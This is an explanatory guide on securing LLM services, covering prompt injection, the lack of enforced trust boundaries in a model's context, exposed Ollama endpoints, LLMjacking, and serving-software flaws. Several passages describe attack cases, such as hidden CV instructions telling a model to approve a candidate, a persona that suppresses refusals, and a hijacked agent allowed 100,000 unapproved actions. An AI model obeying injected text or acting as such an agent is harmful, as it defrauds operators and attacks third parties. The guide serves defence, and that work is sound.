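# Securing language model services against scripted prompt injection

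## What an LLM service consists of and where instructions enter it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by continuing the text it receives. The attacker places instructions in text the model will process, such as a chat message or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the ones its operator wrote. The attacker needs a way to put text in front of the model, but not a stolen password or an ordinary software bug. When a company uses an LLM to answer its customers, every customer has that access. A script can try thousands of wordings, so the attack can be worthwhile even if few attempts succeed.

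The harm a successful attack can do depends on what actions the model can trigger. Many companies run their model as an LLM service, a separate program that other programs call over a network, and give it access to databases, credentials or payments. Suppose a hypothetical retailer has automated its refunds with a service that reads a customer's message and the order record. The service returns one of three decisions: approve, deny, or refer, which hands the case to an employee. An approval includes an amount of up to 200 euros. The service can also call the payment system, so it can pay a refund before anyone has reviewed the decision.

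### Microservices, containers and Kubernetes

The retailer's website, order database, refund application, language model and payment system are separate programs that call one another over the network, an arrangement developers call microservices. Each program has an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests it accepts and the form they must take. The payment system's API might accept only requests to refund a given sum on a given order. A language model's API is much less restrictive, because its main input can be any text.

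Each of these programs usually runs in a container. Developers first build an image, which *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) defines as a package of all the files a container needs to run. A running container can access its own files and processes but not those of other containers. It doesn't include its own operating system, so all containers on a host machine share the kernel, the core of that machine's operating system. Containers are therefore less isolated from each other than virtual machines, which each have a complete operating system. Kubernetes' *Overview* describes containers as having "relaxed isolation properties".

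Kubernetes, which Google released as open source in 2014, automatically starts containers, replaces the ones that crash and adds more when traffic grows. The operator states how many copies of a program should run and how much memory each should get, and Kubernetes keeps a group of machines, called a cluster, in that state. It also spreads traffic across the copies and stores the passwords and keys they use. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the industry body that hosts the project, found in its annual survey that 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference, which means running a trained model to get output (CNCF, 2026). The share among all companies that host models is probably lower, because 98% of the organisations surveyed had already adopted tools of this kind.

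### One refund request from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The website sends her message and order number to the API gateway, the component that receives outside requests. The gateway checks that she has logged in and has not reached her request limit, then passes the message on without needing to interpret it.

The refund application now assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read for this request. It starts with the operator's instructions, which developers call the system prompt. Here they contain the refund policy and the required answer format. The application then adds the order record (one kettle, 49 euros, delivered on Tuesday) and the customer's message. It keeps these as separate, labelled items, so at this point ordinary software can still identify each one with certainty.

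That certainty ends at the inference server, the software that loads the model and generates text. Ollama and vLLM are common examples. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to one widely used library for running open models, explains how a template joins the labelled items into a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The template puts markers between the items to show whose turn begins where. These markers differ from model to model, even between two models trained from the same base. The markers are also tokens, and the model continues the whole sequence as it would any other. According to the guide, if the template leaves out the marker that opens the model's own turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

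The continuation can be an answer or a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software run a function. For the kettle, the model might first request the courier's delivery note. The refund application fetches the note, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes agents by this loop in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems: the results of the model's output are fed back to it as further context. On the second pass, the model approves 49 euros and issues a tool call to the payment system. The application makes the payment and the customer gets her reply.

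The model never interacts directly with the payment system. It outputs text, and ordinary code turns that text into a payment, so the code can also refuse to make the payment. The retailer wrote only the system prompt and some fields of the order record in the model's context. The customer wrote the message, and the courier wrote the delivery note. Other fields of the order record may contain a marketplace seller's product description or delivery instructions that the customer typed at checkout.

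### Five layers and five trust boundaries

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models as services and places them in a common framework of five layers and five trust boundaries, which are lines between parties that have no reason to trust one another. In its standard case, a cloud provider runs the first three layers and a customer company builds the fourth. The retailer instead downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain, and runs it on its own cluster, so it is responsible for all five layers.

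| Layer | What it contains | In the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Model supply and customisation | Training data, base model, fine-tuned versions | The downloaded model |
| L2 Inference runtime | The engine that schedules requests and generates tokens | The inference server in its container |
| L3 Interface and metering | Authentication, rate limits, billing | The API gateway |
| L4 Context assembly | Code that joins system prompt, user input, documents and tool results | The refund application |
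| L5 Output and downstream use | Answers to users, actions by tools | The decision, the amount and the payment |

The numbers do not give the order of travel. The kettle message passes L3, then L4, then L2, and leaves at L5.

The first trust boundary, TB1, is between the client and the interface, which here are the customer and the gateway. TB2 separates tenants, the different users of one inference server. If the retailer's product-search assistant shares the server with the refund service, a shared cache can make some requests measurably faster, and those timings can reveal what the other application's prompts contain. TB4 separates a model's customer from its provider, and applies here only if the retailer rents its model or machines. TB5 separates the provider from its suppliers, here the publishers of the model and the serving software.

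TB3 differs from the other boundaries because it lies inside the context. It separates three ranks of text, from highest to lowest: the operator's instructions, the user's input, and third-party content such as retrieved documents and tool results. A dishonest customer can cross TB1 legitimately, logged in and within her limits, and do her damage at TB3. She may not be the only attacker. Zhou and colleagues sketch a single application attacked across four of the boundaries, and conclude that a defence tested at one boundary gives little assurance about the security of the whole application.

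### Why nothing enforces the boundary inside the context

At TB1, the gateway checks a credential against its records and rejects anyone whose credential doesn't match. This makes TB1 an enforcement point, a place where software applies a rule regardless of how persuasive the request is. Zhou and colleagues write that current models have no enforcement point at TB3 because all three kinds of text are "merely tokens in the same sequence".

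The inference server inserts the chat template's markers but does not enforce any priority among the texts they mark. Any effect the markers have comes from training, in which developers reward the model for ranking system instructions above user text and user text above tool results. The resulting tendency can be strong and holds on most requests, but when it fails, no other mechanism enforces the ranking.

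There is also evidence that models rely on role markers less than their developers intend. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whose text it is processing. The training passages were identical except for their role markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers. When the probes were then applied to text whose style and markers disagreed, they identified text that read like a user's message as the user's, even when markers labelled it as tool output. This matters because an attacker controls the style of injected text, even though the operator controls the markers. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it cannot directly test a closed commercial model, but the results offer a reason why training on markers alone leaves gaps.

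### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, the retailer's system prompt requires replies to give a decision and an amount, but a customer writes in her complaint that all further replies must rhyme, and the service returns a couplet instead. The couplet is harmless, but it shows that the customer's instruction has overridden the retailer's.

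Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who may never use the service. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter typed nothing unusual. NIST points out that such attacks often harm the legitimate user. In the refund service, a third party could put instructions in the courier's note or the seller's product description, and a filter that examines only the customer's message would miss both.

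NIST defines a jailbreak, by contrast, as a direct attack that gets around restrictions on what a model may output. For example, a user might get a chatbot trained to be polite to swear by asking it to play a sailor's parrot. The terms overlap, since a user can inject a jailbreak, and people confuse them often enough that the software developer Willison (2024) wrote a post to complain about it. The difference matters to the retailer because output restrictions don't forbid approving refunds, which is the service's job. A model that refuses every dangerous request its maker could think of may therefore still approve a refund that the customer has no right to.

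### The comparison with SQL injection

Security staff who are new to prompt injection tend to class it with a flaw they already know, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If the retailer's website lets staff search orders by surname, the program might build each query by pasting what they type into a line of SQL. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then change what the query does, and the database may return every order it holds. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately, and the database treats whatever fills the slot as a surname, never as a command. The flaw still occurs when developers build queries by pasting strings together.

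NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection because in both cases data and instructions share a channel. A March 2026 CNCF article on running LLMs under Kubernetes goes further and calls prompt injection "the LLM equivalent of SQL injection".

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post. He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers could enforce that distinction. An LLM doesn't distinguish instructions from data, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". Some defences train a model to prefer instructions or highlight which text is data, but he argues that they are trying to add a distinction the underlying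 technology lacks.

David C instead compares an LLM to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. The refund service fits this description well, since it can pay out money and the customer cannot. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable" one. The operator can therefore only make attacks less likely and less harmful, and keep LLMs out of tasks where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

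The NCSC's view seems the sounder guide here. NIST's position is closer to it than its SQL analogy suggests, because NIST also discusses designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output once malicious users can reach it. The problem with the analogy is that a web developer will infer that an equivalent of the parameterised query is available to install. If the retailer's payment code enforces the 200-euro limit, one bad decision costs at most 200 euros, but if only the system prompt states the limit, it is just more text in the context, and an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore it.

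### What Kubernetes isolates and what it cannot judge

The same CNCF article describes a typical installation. An engineer runs Ollama in a pod, the Kubernetes unit that holds one or more containers, gives it a network address inside the cluster and points a chat interface at it. Kubernetes accurately reports healthy pods, clean logs and steady use of resources. It schedules and isolates the workload, but it cannot determine whether a prompt is acceptable, whether a response contains confidential data, or whether the model ought to have a particular tool. Nor can it distinguish a legitimate refund from an illegitimate one, because both use the same container, the same network path and the same well-formed call to the payment system.

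From the ten LLM risks listed by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security checklists, the article picks four for Kubernetes operators:

- Prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first.
- Disclosure of sensitive information, as when a model repeats an access key that someone left in the system prompt.
- The supply chain. Nobody can read a model file the way they read source code, and a download labelled "latest" may behave differently next month.
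- Excessive agency, meaning that the model has more tools or freedom than its task requires.

CNCF recommends a policy layer in front of the model, similar to an API gateway but able to inspect prompts, responses and tool calls. Keeping these rules out of the inference server is sensible because the server's job is to generate text, and the rules will change more often than the server does. A rule that blocks every tool call outside a fixed list works whatever the model has read, while a rule that searches prompts for injection is weaker because it has to recognise malicious language, which attackers can keep rephrasing. A policy layer also cannot verify the model file itself, as the article acknowledges, so that check belongs at deployment.

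The article's further claim that providers take care of these controls in managed services such as ChatGPT or Claude is too strong for business applications. In Zhou and colleagues' map, the developer still runs L4 when a provider runs L1 to L3, and a provider's general-purpose filter cannot determine which of the retailer's orders qualify for a refund.

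## Finding the model endpoints that outsiders can reach

The API gateway in the refund service checks logins and counts requests, but only for traffic that passes through it. If the inference server behind it also has a public address, an outsider can send prompts straight to the model, with no login, no request limit and none of the retailer's instructions. The outsider could then use the retailer's hardware for free or copy a model the retailer had trained on its own data. This access alone would not let them trigger a refund, because the refund application makes the payment call and they have bypassed it. But some inference servers also let any caller add and delete models, so an outsider could replace the model that decides on refunds.

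An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests. To find the ones outsiders can reach, a company lists every program that serves a model, checks which network address each one listens on, and tries to connect from outside its network. It requires a login for any endpoint that must stay reachable, shuts down any that nobody owns, and repeats the process on a schedule.

### Listing everything that serves a model

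The inventory should cover at least what attackers already search for. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an automated attack tool that looks for open models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, lists its targets:

- model servers that a company hosts itself and that are open by default
- AI gateways that sit in front of a company's paid accounts with model providers
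- internal test systems that someone set up in a hurry
- servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools

Workflow builders also belong on the list. Staff use these programs, such as Flowise, to assemble LLM applications from ready-made blocks, and the programs often store the passwords and keys for everything the blocks connect to. When the security company Sekoia ran a decoy Flowise server, an intruder stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent.

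The retailer's list might include the refund server, the product-search assistant, a test copy left over from the launch, and a workflow that someone in marketing built to summarise reviews. The security team probably knows about the first two. It can find the others in the cluster's list of services, in the cloud bill (machines with graphics processors are expensive and easy to spot), and in code repositories. Each entry should list a named owner, the address, the model, and the keys and tools the program can use.

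Staff also send data to model endpoints that other people run. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, which reposts an August 2026 diary from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a decoy model server that a stranger had added to a list of "free" LLM backends. The decoy received somebody's real coding session, including its history, file listings and the tools on that person's machine. A malicious operator could have read all of it and altered the replies. The inventory should therefore record which outside endpoints the company's coding assistants call.

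### Checking which address each server listens on

The network addresses a server program listens on determine who can connect to it. By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS's study of exposed Ollama servers, points out that a single configuration change removes this restriction. Setting the address to 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama accept connections on every network address the machine has. People usually make this change for an innocent reason, such as using the model from a second computer. But if the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can use the model too.

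Containers make it easier to expose an endpoint by mistake. A program that listens only on 127.0.0.1 inside a container cannot receive requests from outside it, so Ollama's official container image already sets the address to 0.0.0.0. That setting is normal in a container and tells the operator little about exposure, which depends on how the host machine passes traffic in. Docker, the most common tool for running containers on one machine, publishes a container's port on all of the host's addresses unless the operator names a narrower one. It also writes its own forwarding rules, so a simple host firewall may show the port as closed while Docker keeps it open. Publishing the port on the host's 127.0.0.1 address avoids both problems.

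In Kubernetes, the equivalent setting is the type of a service, the object that gives a group of pods a stable address. A service of the default type is reachable only from inside the cluster. For the LoadBalancer type, the cloud provider creates a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over several machines. On many clouds, it gets a public address unless the configuration specifies an internal one. An engineer at the retailer who wants to test the refund model from home can change that one word and forget to change it back, and Kubernetes would still report the pods as healthy.

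These mistakes would matter less if the server authenticated callers. Ollama doesn't, because it was built to run on one person's own machine, where anyone who could connect was assumed to have permission. It accepts connections from the internet on the same basis. vLLM requires a key only if the operator sets one.

### Looking from outside the network

Configuration files show which endpoints an engineer intended to expose, but a firewall rule or a forgotten load balancer can change which ones outsiders can reach. The test therefore has to run from a machine outside the company's network with no special access. It should cover every public address the company owns, including those in its cloud accounts.

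Cisco's study of exposed Ollama servers lists the default ports of common model software: 11434 for Ollama, 8000 for vLLM, 8000 or 8080 for llama.cpp, 1234 for LM Studio and 4891 for GPT4All. A company checking its own addresses should scan all ports, because someone may have moved a server off its default. When a port answers, a harmless request can show whether the server runs prompts for anyone. Cisco sent a trivial question with a known answer. A correct reply meant that the server was open to anyone, while an HTTP status code of 401 or 403 meant that it had refused the caller.

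Search engines such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA continuously index devices reachable from the internet, and a company can look up its own addresses there. This is quick and shows what attackers can see, but finding nothing there doesn't prove that nothing is exposed. Cisco warns that it could find only servers that Shodan had already indexed and correctly identified.

### Why the published counts differ so widely

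Researchers have used the same methods to estimate how many model servers are exposed worldwide. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA's index for the signatures of 15 frameworks, such as a default port combined with a page title. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, almost half of them Ollama. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports the results of LeakIX's own scans. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys to count every Ollama host that appeared over 293 days of scanning.

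| Source | Method | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | FOFA index, April 2025 | Services that matched Ollama's signature | 155,423 |
| Cisco | Shodan index, then a test request | Servers reachable without a login | 1,139 |
| LeakIX | Own scanner, 2026 | Servers reachable without a login | 12,269 |
| SentinelLABS | Censys scans over 293 days | Hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |

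Much of the spread between the counts arises because the SentinelLABS figure is cumulative, and 36% of its hosts appeared in exactly one observation. Many were on home or telecom networks, where providers often reassign addresses, so one computer may well appear as several hosts. A core of about 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of observations. The size of that core is a better guide than the full total of 175,108 to how many servers an attacker can rely on, and it is within a factor of two of LeakIX's count.

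The studies also use different thresholds for exposure. A signature match means only that something resembling Ollama answered. All 1,139 servers in Cisco's study accepted connections without a login, but only 214 had a running model that replied. The rest were still a risk, because an outsider could upload a model or change the configuration. Hou and colleagues tested a random sample of 384 Ollama services and found that 80% responded to unauthenticated calls, though the endpoints that generate text responded in only 57% of cases. Under 3% of vLLM services responded at all.

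These differences don't fully explain why the studies disagree. If 80% of Hou and colleagues' Ollama services were open, about 125,000 were open in April 2025, ten times what LeakIX found the following year. LeakIX's scanner may cover much less of the internet. The FOFA data may also contain duplicates and decoys. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name that shared just two IP addresses. They attribute this to mass-produced hosting, but a decoy that imitates many products at once would look much the same. The studies also rank countries differently. The Hacker News (2026) reports that China had the largest share of the SentinelLABS hosts, a little over 30%, while the other three studies put the United States first. It seems safe to say that tens of thousands of Ollama servers are open at any time, but these studies don't support a more precise estimate.

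SentinelLABS also reports that over 48% of its hosts advertise tool calling, and treats this as the most serious risk it found. An Ollama server lists its model's capabilities on request, and "tools" on that list means the model can write tool calls. Ollama leaves running them to the program that sent the prompt, so a stranger who prompts the retailer's bare inference server gets only text. The danger arises when the exposed program runs the tools itself, as an MCP server, a workflow builder or the refund application would. The 48% is therefore better evidence of which models people download than of how many databases are open to strangers, and it is a reason to record in the inventory which programs execute tool calls.

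### Requiring a login

For endpoints that have to stay reachable, LeakIX recommends a reverse proxy, a small server that forwards only requests carrying the correct secret token. A firewall rule should limit the model's own port to trusted addresses, because otherwise callers can bypass the proxy by connecting directly to port 11434. The retailer can use its existing API gateway as the proxy, so its main task is to make sure that no other route leads to the model. The proxy should also keep the access log, since Ollama doesn't record requests by default.

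Users have asked Ollama's developers for a built-in login since October 2023. LeakIX reports that the project rejected working code for one in September 2024 and told users to put a proxy in front of Ollama instead. The founder argued that companies authenticate users in many ways, so Ollama should concentrate on serving requests. LeakIX calls this negligence. It points to the databases Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch, which also started with open defaults and added protection only after attackers had compromised thousands of installations.

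LeakIX's argument about defaults is persuasive, since many people who install Ollama are not network engineers. Its claim that nobody uses a proxy goes beyond its evidence, because a scan for open servers cannot count servers that a proxy protects. The dispute makes little practical difference to a company, which has to add the login itself and should assume that any new copy of the software starts without one.

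Cisco also suggests moving servers off their default ports and removing product names from their replies. Both make a server harder to find by casual search, but a full port scan will find it anyway, so the server still needs to require a login.

A login also limits who can exploit flaws in the server software. Ollama has had several such flaws, including a memory leak, and anyone on the internet can try each new one against an open server on the day it becomes public. A login does not stop prompt injection by the retailer's customers, because they have valid accounts.

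### Removing what has no owner and checking again

When nobody claims a server on the list, the safest course is to cut off its network access, wait a week or two for complaints, and then delete it. Cutting access first protects the company immediately and can be reversed if something still depends on the server, such as the monthly accounts. Any keys the server held also need replacing, especially if it was ever open to the internet, because deleting the server does not cancel keys that someone has already copied.

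The checks have to be frequent because attackers find new servers within hours. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher's decoy that imitated an AI server. Shodan found it within three hours after it went live, and requests that looked like reconnaissance began an hour later. An annual audit would leave a mistake like the engineer's load balancer open for months. It is better to run the outside test automatically every day and after each deployment, and set a Shodan alert for the company's addresses. The full inventory, which needs people to answer questions about ownership, can be done less often, perhaps every quarter.

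### What intruders do with an open endpoint

Most of what is known about this comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers leave open to record who connects. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, logged 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign* places 80,469 of those sessions in the twelve days from 28 December to 8 January.

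GreyNoise distinguished two campaigns. In one, attackers abused functions such as Ollama's model download to make the decoy connect to machines they controlled. In the other, they tried more than 70 models in search of misconfigured proxies, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). A company that rents a commercial model often sets up such a proxy to hold its paid key, so that staff don't each need one. If the proxy doesn't require a login, strangers can spend the company's money without seeing the key. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes GreyNoise's assessment that the people behind the scans were professionals building lists of targets.

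Once attackers have such a list, the next stage is to resell access. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026 on decoys run by their company, Pillar Security. Techzine gives the average as 972 a day and describes three linked groups. According to *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), the operation's automated scanners used Shodan and Censys to find unauthenticated APIs and exposed development servers. The operators then tested the quality of each server's access and sold it through a marketplace advertised on Telegram and Discord. LLMjacking is the general name for using someone else's model access without permission, whether through an open endpoint or a stolen key. Researchers first documented it in May 2024.

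Honeypot totals show that scanners will find an open server, but they are a poor measure of how many companies suffer losses. One scanner can produce thousands of sessions, and a research company with more decoys records more of them. Much of the traffic also isn't about AI. The decoy in Kaspersky's account handled over 113,000 requests in a month, and 23% were aimed at discovering or exploiting AI software.

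During 2026 researchers also caught attackers using exposed models to run attacks on other people. Zenity Labs saw three separate operators use its decoys this way between March and May. Two had connected automated penetration-testing tools, which search a target for weaknesses, and the third was running a coding agent with a persona designed to suppress refusals. Sysdig describes a similar case in which the attacker needed only an Ollama server that answered requests, not a software flaw. An automated penetration-testing tool makes hundreds of model calls per attack, and nobody meters them on an exposed private server.

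The tool Symantec uncovered went furthest. Its operators sent their complete instructions to a decoy, apparently believing it was a working model. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the instructions defined about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including scanning for new targets, stealing credentials and installing cryptocurrency miners. The hijacked model was to plan the attacks, and the attackers' own software would carry out each step against other victims. Hijacking a model would give the attackers free computing power and anonymity, with no account for a provider to close.

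The decoy did not run any of the tools, so the capture shows the design but not how well it works on a real model. The capture does show why obscurity offers little protection. Most AI software, including 89% of the endpoints Cisco found, accepts requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so one scanner can search for nearly all of it.

### Stolen keys and the resale market

The largest bills on record come from stolen credentials, which an outside port scan cannot detect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations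 before they cut off access.

The intruders most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials: GitHub access tokens, the tokens that keep a user logged in, or the service account keys that programs use to identify themselves. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, used a misconfigured service account key to reach a model API. It also ran a fake sign-up page that persuaded visitors to paste in data containing an active login token. With that token, the group didn't need a password or a second authentication factor.

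Google also found that some groups break in while others run what it calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access and sell it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one called Jet Night, which sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250, and Google infers that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, about 17 every second, and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At that rate, the charges build up long before an invoice arrives, which is one reason to combine spending limits with rate limiting.

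Some of these intruders deliberately stayed below alert thresholds. One group collected keys from public GitHub repositories and tested each with requests too small to set off the victim's alarms. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes another attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the abuse had cost. A tiny request from an unfamiliar address may therefore be the only warning before expensive requests begin.

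The inventory should therefore include keys as well as servers. For each key that can call a model, it should record who owns the key, where it is stored and which models it may use. The company should also search its repositories, including private ones, for keys pasted into code. In Mandiant's cases, intruders copied private code and searched it for further credentials.

Even a complete list of keys and servers would have missed several of Mandiant's cases, because the victims had never used the cloud provider's language models. The attackers switched the models on and ran them at the victim's expense. A company can prevent this by blocking model services in every cloud account that doesn't need them. The cloud security company Wiz describes an attacker with stolen Amazon keys who tried to call models through Amazon's Bedrock service and created new users with permission to do so. Every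 attempt failed because the organisation had set service control policies, which apply to a whole account and which even its administrators cannot override. Where such a block isn't practical, Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security incident.

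## Securing the serving software and its containers

A login keeps strangers away from the inference server, but the server software has bugs like any other program. An attacker who finds one may be able to read customers' messages or run commands on the machine, even if the model resists every prompt injection. The defences are mostly ones that administrators already use for web servers, such as regular updates and containers with few privileges.

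### A memory leak in Ollama's model loader

The best-documented recent case is CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama that the security company Cyera found and named Bleeding Llama. A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded software flaw. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), classifies Bleeding Llama as an out-of-bounds read, meaning that a program reads past the end of the memory that holds some data and picks up whatever is stored next to it.

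The error was in the code that loads model files. Ollama uses a file format called GGUF, which has a header listing how many numbers each part of the model contains. When Ollama converted these numbers to a different precision, usually to make the model smaller, it read as many as the header listed without checking whether the file contained that many. If the header listed a million numbers and the file held only a thousand, Ollama kept reading into its own working memory and copied data from there into the converted model.

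Ollama's developers wrote it in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to read out of bounds. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that the conversion code used Go's "unsafe" package, which lets programmers bypass that protection.

The working memory of an inference server contains the text of the requests it is handling. MITRE lists system prompts, other users' conversations, API keys and environment variables among the data that could leak. For the retailer, this data would include customers' complaints, their order records, the refund policy and any password that an engineer had passed to the container as an environment variable, which is a common way to configure containers. Ollama's function for uploading models to other servers also needed no login, so an attacker could use it to retrieve the converted file with the leaked memory inside.

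Every version of Ollama before 0.17.1 had the flaw, but an attacker had to connect to Ollama itself to exploit it. Cyera writes that Ollama listens on all network addresses by default, which is true of the official container image but not of a copy installed directly on a computer. Cyera also says about 300,000 servers are exposed, far more than the published scans found, but doesn't state how it got that number.

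Servers on internal networks were at risk too. In the retailer's cluster, customers could not have exploited the flaw through the gateway, because it forwards only refund requests. But Kubernetes lets every pod connect to every other pod by default, so an intruder who had broken into the website could have connected to Ollama from there. Cyera was most concerned about companies where thousands of employees share one Ollama server, and about developers who connect coding assistants to Ollama. The assistants send file contents to the model, which end up in the same memory.

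*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), a guide for administrators, reports that the attack doesn't crash the server or produce an error in its logs. When the guide appeared on 10 May 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack that used the flaw, but logs without errors are weak evidence that none took place. An operator who ran an old version on a reachable network should replace every key the server held. Network logs are more useful than Ollama's own because they may show Ollama uploading a model to an unfamiliar address.

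### The 68 days between the fix and the warning

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026. Ollama acknowledged it on 25 February and released the fix the same day in version 0.17.1, but did not describe it as a security update in the release notes. Cyera warned Ollama the next day that users would not know they needed to upgrade.

Ollama had asked Cyera to obtain the CVE number. Cyera applied to MITRE on 2 March and still had no number in late April, when it turned to Echo, another organisation that can assign them. Echo assigned one within two days. The official record appeared on 4 May, 68 days after the fix.

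Meanwhile, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers handle newly found flaws, had published a separate warning dated 22 April. *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes an almost identical flaw, CVE-2026-5757, which Jeremy Brown had found with the help of AI. CERT/CC had been unable to reach Ollama and told readers that no patch existed. An administrator who read this would have concluded that upgrading was pointless, although version 0.17.1 had been available for eight weeks.

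The fix probably stops the leak that Brown found, since CERT/CC and Cyera describe the same missing check. But CERT/CC also mentions that an attacker might write to memory, and NewMaxx found no public statement that the fix covers this second report.

NewMaxx advises administrators to follow CVE records instead of Ollama's release notes. In this case, administrators who relied on those records would have been exposed until May, while a company that upgraded every month would have had the fix by late March without knowing that it mattered. For software that changes this quickly, it seems better to upgrade routinely and to treat CVE alerts as a reason to upgrade sooner.

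### Crashes, code execution and attacks through a browser

A company can't avoid these problems by switching to another inference server. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, including memory-handling errors. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes how an attacker could exhaust vLLM's memory without logging in. *CVE-2026-65315 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a similar problem in Ollama. The server reserved as much memory as the length fields in a model file called for, so a false length could crash it.

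A crash interrupts refunds until Kubernetes restarts the server. Flaws that let an attacker write to a running program's memory are more serious, because the attacker may be able to make the program execute their own instructions. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes one with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which llama.cpp's developers fixed on 24 November 2026. It affected an optional component that spreads a model across several machines. A company that runs its model on one machine can leave that component switched off.

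The policy layer in front of the model needs the same attention. Palmer (2026) reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that LiteLLM, a gateway many companies use to connect their applications to model providers, had two high-risk flaws in October 2026. Such a gateway holds the company's paid keys, so a break-in there can cost the company more than a break-in at the inference server.

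Attackers have already used a flaw in Ray, a framework that distributes machine-learning work across computers. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains how an attacker could run commands on a developer's machine if the developer visited a malicious website or loaded a malicious advertisement. The attack uses DNS rebinding, in which the website's owner changes the network address behind the site's name after the page has loaded, so that the browser sends the page's next requests to a program on the visitor's computer. Ray had a check meant to reject requests from browsers based on how they identified themselves, but Firefox and Safari could get around it.

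Researchers disclosed the Ray flaw in November 2025, and version 2.52.0 fixes it. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. That month NVIDIA also patched NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents. Researchers had used DNS rebinding to reach Ollama through NemoClaw and permanently alter a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

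These two cases qualify the advice to have servers listen only on 127.0.0.1. That setting blocks connections from other computers, but a browser on the same computer can still send an attacker's requests to the server. If the retailer's engineers test the refund model on laptops they also use for browsing, the test copies should hold no production keys or customer data.

### Model files and packages from outside

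An operator can also install malicious code without knowing it. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. All of them ran code as soon as someone loaded them.

A model file can do this because many older ones use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions that Python executes while reading the file. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their descriptions, and the retailer should accept only this format from its Python tools. GGUF doesn't contain Python instructions either, but as the Ollama leak showed, a file that contains only data can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw of this sort from June 2026, in which a malicious model could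 run code on the machine that loaded it.

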